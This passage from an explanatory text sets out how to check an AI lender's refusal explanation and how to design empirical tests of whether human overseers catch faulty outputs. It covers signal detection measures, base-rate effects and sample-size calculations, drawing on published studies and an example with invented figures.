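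The middle version fits the Court's description well. It also spares the applicant from having to answer counterfactual questions, which participants in the alien experiments found harder than any other kind. The lender still has to state the changes correctly, and naming the debt ratio alone would mislead the applicant. Sending a set of 175 rules would probably fail the Court's test for the same reason as sending the algorithm, even though the rules would be in plain words.

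### An order for checking the refusal

An adviser can combine these checks, beginning with those that need the least help from the lender.

1. Compare the file with the applicant's own documents before reading the rules. The adviser confirms that she missed two payments, earns 28,000 and has a debt ratio of 45%, and that the ratio does not include a loan she has repaid. An error here may be enough to reverse the refusal. Correct data show nothing about whether the rules are acceptable.

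2. Trace the refusal through the rules. R1 and R2 both fire, and refusal takes priority over approval, so the refusal follows from the stated policy. If it did not, the adviser could complain at once. This check can't show that the lender's software follows the policy.

3. Ask the lender what the rules are. The adviser needs to know whether they are the model or a surrogate, which inputs the model receives and whether the explanation leaves any of them out. For a surrogate, the adviser should also ask for its fidelity among refused applicants. The answers show how much weight the rules can bear, but the adviser has to take the lender's word for them, and even perfect fidelity would not rule out a hidden feature.

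4. Ask for the output in changed cases. According to the rules, the lender should still refuse her if her income were 31,000, and also if her debt ratio were 38%, but should approve her if both were true. The lender should then change inputs that the rules don't mention, such as her postcode or sex. A result that contradicts the rules proves that they do not fully describe the model. A few results that agree with them are weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently in other cases or use a proxy that nobody thought to change. The applicant can't run these tests herself, so if the lender refuses, she may need a regulator or a court.

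5. Question each ground separately. The adviser asks why the factor should affect repayment, and whether the lender's past behavior could have produced the pattern. Suppose the lender used to offer payment breaks to customers who fell behind, but only if they earned at least 30,000. Fewer of them would have defaulted, and a program could have learned R1 from the result. The income threshold would then reflect the help that the lender gave, much as the asthma rule reflected intensive care. An adviser who finds something like this has a strong argument against R1. However, R2 would still be enough to refuse her, so the adviser would have to challenge that rule as well. Finding nothing wrong is less conclusive, especially if the lender has not explained how it chose its thresholds.

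6. Compare refusals across groups. This requires records of many decisions, which a regulator or a consumer organization is more likely to get than one applicant. The comparison can show that R1 falls much harder on one group. It can't show why, and whether the difference makes the rule unlawful depends on the country and, in the United States, on a case that is still in court.

These steps don't show whether our applicant would have repaid the loan. Fok and Weld argue that people should judge reliance on an AI system by what they could expect when they decided, not by how it turned out. They ask whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the patient was then unlucky. The adviser can judge the refusal the same way. If the data were right, the software followed the rules and the grounds for refusal stand up to questioning, the lender acted reasonably on what it knew.

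## Testing whether people can check an explanation before relying on it

An adviser who follows these steps can still make mistakes, especially if the explanation is long. The lender can measure how often this happens by giving people a mix of sound and faulty cases and counting the faults they catch.

Lenders may have a legal reason to test whether their staff can check an explanation. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, and the overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly and override it. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with empirical tests as ways to show compliance. A checklist might ask whether someone has warned the overseers that people tend to trust automated outputs too much. An empirical test would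 measure whether the overseers notice bad outputs and override them. The checklist is much cheaper, but an organization could satisfy every item on it even if its staff miss most of the errors.

### Choosing the task, the readers and the cases

People can do well at one reading task and badly at another, so the test should use the task that matters in practice. Siu and colleagues describe a study by Bollin and colleagues of people taking a course in Z, a formal language for specifying software. The participants were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

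An adviser mainly needs to confirm that a refusal follows from the rules, while an applicant wants to know what would change it. The lender should test each task on the people who will do it. Credit analysts would probably score higher than applicants, so their scores are poor evidence that applicants can use a refusal letter.

Language models are cheaper to test than people but may make different mistakes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models that checked AI-written clinical notes had particular trouble noticing omissions. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

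To find out how many rules are too many, the lender might compare versions with 3, 6, 12 and 24 rules, keeping the layout and the number of defined terms the same. Conflicts are harder to hold constant, because each new rule may overlap with existing ones. If conflicts increase with length, the lender can't tell whether the conflicts or the length caused the mistakes. A separate group should see each version, since anyone who had learned R1 to R3 from the 3-rule version would have a head start on the longer ones. The cases should also require similar reasoning in every version.

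A faulty case for a consistency check has an output that doesn't follow from the rules. For example, it could show an approval for someone with a stable job, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 45%. Readers will catch this error only if they notice that R2 overrides R3. Another case could show a refusal for someone no rule applies to, which tests whether readers remember the default.

Reasonableness is harder to test because people may disagree about the right answer. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out that researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can measure whether people detect unfair outputs. The lender could plant a rule that its lawyers consider clearly unlawful, but that test would not show how well readers judge borderline rules.

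The lender should record each answer, how long it took and how confident the reader was. Confidence can help a supervisor choose which answers to recheck, but only if people are less sure of their wrong answers. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, people were only slightly less sure when they were wrong.

Some readers should also work under the time limit of the real job, for example three minutes per refusal. The lender should test the limit with both a short and a long version of the explanation, to see whether it impairs readers' checking more with the long one.

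### Scoring sound and faulty cases separately

Suppose half the cases are faulty. A reader who accepts every case scores 100% on the sound ones and 0% on the faulty ones, or 50% overall. A reader who rejects every case also scores 50%, as does, on average, a reader who tosses a coin.

Real readers can be closer to blanket acceptance than their overall score suggests. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. The table shows what those rates would mean in two different mixtures of cases:

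| Reader | Sound cases accepted | Faulty cases rejected | Overall score if half are faulty | Overall score if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| Experts in *EduPanel* | 90% | 44% | 67% | 88% |

When only 5% of cases are faulty, the reader who catches nothing gets a higher overall score than the experts. For the same reason, agreement rates in real work are hard to interpret. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, gives an example in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In 95% of cases, Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. That would be reassuring if the tool was right in those cases, but alarming if the officers also accepted its mistakes. An auditor can't tell which happened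 without cases that are known to be faulty.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker recommend signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell faulty outputs from sound ones (sensitivity) from how ready they are to report a fault (response bias). Let $H$ be the share of faulty cases that a reader rejects and $F$ the share of sound cases that the reader rejects. The standard measure of sensitivity is

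$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve. Sensitivity is zero whenever $H = F$, as it is for someone who guesses. For the experts, it is $z(0.44) - z(0.10) \approx 1.13$. Under the usual assumptions of the theory, people with the same sensitivity could catch about 73% of the errors if they were willing to reject 30% of the sound outputs. If the lender's advisers have reasonable sensitivity but rarely object, encouraging them to object more may help. If their sensitivity is low, they need a clearer explanation or better training.

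A test in which half the cases are faulty may overstate how many faults people would catch at work. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and the miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common. Checking rules is a different task, but the lender could guard against the same problem by giving one group a much smaller share of faulty cases. That group would need many more cases to include enough faulty ones.

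### Results that look better than they should

Telling people to put accuracy first can hide mistakes they would make if they worked faster, as it may have done in the alien experiments. The sign of this is that accuracy stays level while response times rise as explanations get more complex. The group with a time limit shows whether the extra time was protecting accuracy.

Excluding people who fail practice questions can hide the readers who most need a simpler explanation. Lage and colleagues kept 41% of the people they recruited. Suppose that those people were right 90% of the time and that the rest would have guessed, with a 50% chance of being right. Accuracy for everyone would then be

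$$0.41 \times 0.90 + 0.59 \times 0.50 \approx 66\%$$

The assumption about guessing is pessimistic, but it shows how much excluding people can affect the result. The lender should report how many people it excluded from each group and why, and repeat the analysis with everyone included. A higher exclusion rate for the longest version would suggest that its remaining readers were unusually able.

Opinion ratings can favor the explanation that helps people less. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to judge whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain level. A simulated AI suggested answers, 75% of which were right. It supported each one with either a list of the main ingredients or photographs of four similar plates. The 65 people who used both kinds of explanation gave these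 results:

| | Ingredient list | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |
| Overall accuracy, weighted by how often the AI was right | 73% | 74% |

People preferred the list but overruled fewer bad suggestions with it. The overall scores were almost equal, so an average would have hidden this difference. In another experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of giving their own. Their accuracy was 64% with both explanations, and this time 62% preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues think the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions could ignore them. For the same reason, an adviser who can predict the lender's output from its rules might not question a refusal at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems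 in practice* (2026) reports that controlled studies of oversight still rely mostly on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

Asking people to think aloud can change the result too. When 11 people thought aloud while making their own decisions, 8 preferred the photographs, much like the people in the prediction experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made the participants think harder about the explanations. The lender would do better to let people work in silence and interview them afterwards.

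Even a realistic task may not reproduce the pressures of a job. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people receiving welfare payments. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but managers set targets that put volume before accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review. A test that rewards people only for accuracy would not reveal this problem.

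### Predicting the output without knowing the rule

An explanation may also misrepresent the model, and the lender needs to know how much this affects readers. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 people who had at least a bachelor's degree (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026). Each person saw wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. The AI labeled a line A if one short stretch of it contained a peak, and B if that stretch contained a valley. Other parts of the line had similar peaks and valleys, so people needed the explanation, a colored highlight, to know where to look.

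The researchers varied how much of the highlight covered the relevant stretch of the line, moving the rest onto an irrelevant part next to it. They call this overlap "correctness", but it is closer to internal fidelity than to the correctness of a prediction, since the simulated AI was always right. Each participant saw one level of overlap, practiced on 20 lines with feedback, and then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

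| Overlap | People | Average accuracy | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the difference in accuracy between 70% and 55% overlap was small and not significant. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7.

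With a fully correct highlight, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others stayed near chance, a split that the averages hide. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them.

People who predicted accurately did not always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 accurate predictors, 12 described it correctly, 9 described something else and 2 gave no pattern. Conversely, at 85% overlap, 9 of the 17 people who described the rule correctly scored below 80%. Some accurate predictors may have understood the pattern without being able to put it into words, and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct without showing much understanding.

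Ratings were a poor substitute for either measure. At 70% overlap, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted only slightly better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the highlight was fully correct, but usually almost not at all when it wasn't.

These results come from highlights on abstract lines, so the point at which accuracy fell may not apply to rules. But the gap between predicting and describing could easily occur with the lender's rules. An adviser who thinks that two missed payments alone lead to refusal would be right about 96% of the applicants with that record, but would misstate R1 and never raise its income threshold as an objection. The lender can measure just prediction if advisers only have to anticipate decisions, but if they have to judge the grounds, it should also test whether they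 know what those grounds are, perhaps with multiple-choice questions so that the result depends less on writing skill.

### How many answers are enough

Baer and colleagues had planned for scores with a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points, but with the fully correct highlight the standard deviation was 23.7 points. The extra variation probably contributed to the inconclusive comparison between 100% and 85%.

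The lender can estimate how many answers it needs before recruiting anyone. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two accuracies, the number of independent answers needed for each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09+0.16)}{0.10^2} = 196$$

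The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a smaller difference requires many more answers, about 680 per version for a fall to 85%. If the lender wants to measure how many faults people catch, all of these answers must be about faulty cases.

Answers from the same person are not independent, because someone who misunderstands the rules will make the same mistake repeatedly. If each person judges $m$ faulty cases and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's answers, the number of people needed is roughly

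$$\frac{196\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]}{m}$$

With ten faulty cases each, the lender needs the following numbers for each version:

| Correlation between one person's answers | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 38 |
| 0.2 | 55 |

The spread of scores in Baer and colleagues' study implies a correlation of about 0.22 between answers from the same person, among people with the fully correct highlight. At that level, 20 answers from one person give about as much information as four answers from different people. The lender could run a small pilot to estimate the correlation for its own rules.

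The analysis also has to allow for this correlation, because treating all the answers as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. A mixed model can do this. It is a regression that estimates differences between people, and can estimate differences between cases, separately from the effect of the explanation.

### Setting a limit on the number of rules

All the figures in this example are invented. The lender uses a neural network and has four surrogates of different lengths. It recruits 60 advisers for each surrogate. Every adviser judges 20 cases, half of them faulty, and has three minutes per case. Before the test, the lender decides that advisers must catch at least 80% of the faults. The intervals are based on an assumed correlation of 0.2 between answers from the same person.

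| Rules | Fidelity among refusals | Sound cases accepted | Faulty cases caught (95% interval) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 96% | 92% (88–96%) | 94% |
| 6 | 93% | 95% | 89% (85–93%) | 92% |
| 12 | 97% | 95% | 83% (78–88%) | 89% |
| 24 | 99% | 96% | 68% (62–74%) | 82% |

The limit should be six rules, because that is the longest version whose whole interval is above 80%. With 12 rules, advisers caught 83% of the faults in the test, but the true rate could be as low as 78%. The lender could test the 12-rule version on more people, but if the estimate stayed at 83%, it would need about 170 to rule out a rate below 80%. Testing eight or nine rules might be a better use of the money. If the lender had set its requirement for overall accuracy instead, even the 24-rule version would have passed, although advisers missed almost a third of its faults.

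The lender could also limit how many more errors people may make with a longer version than with the shortest one. Baer and colleagues set their limit at 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20 answers. They treated a difference as small only if the data ruled out a loss above that limit. The lack of a significant difference would not have been enough, because a small study can easily miss a serious loss.

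If the lender also requires 95% fidelity among refusals, none of the four versions is acceptable. The lender could test a clearer layout of the 12 rules or replace the network with a model that needs fewer. It should not lower either requirement just because it has seen the results. The limit applies only to similar readers, cases, layouts and deadlines, so the lender would need a new test before sending the six rules to applicants.

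Testing can continue once the explanation is in use. The EDPS recommends threat image projection, which airports use to keep baggage screeners alert. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they caught them. The lender could add invented faulty refusals to its reviewers' work in the same way, provided none reaches a customer.

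These planted cases can include a higher share of faults than the real ones. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who labeled blood cells on a commercial platform, where 20% of the unlabeled images were cancerous. Participants got feedback only on separate images with known answers. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabeled images. When half were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The lender would therefore have to decide how many sound refusals it is willing to have rechecked to catch more faulty ones.
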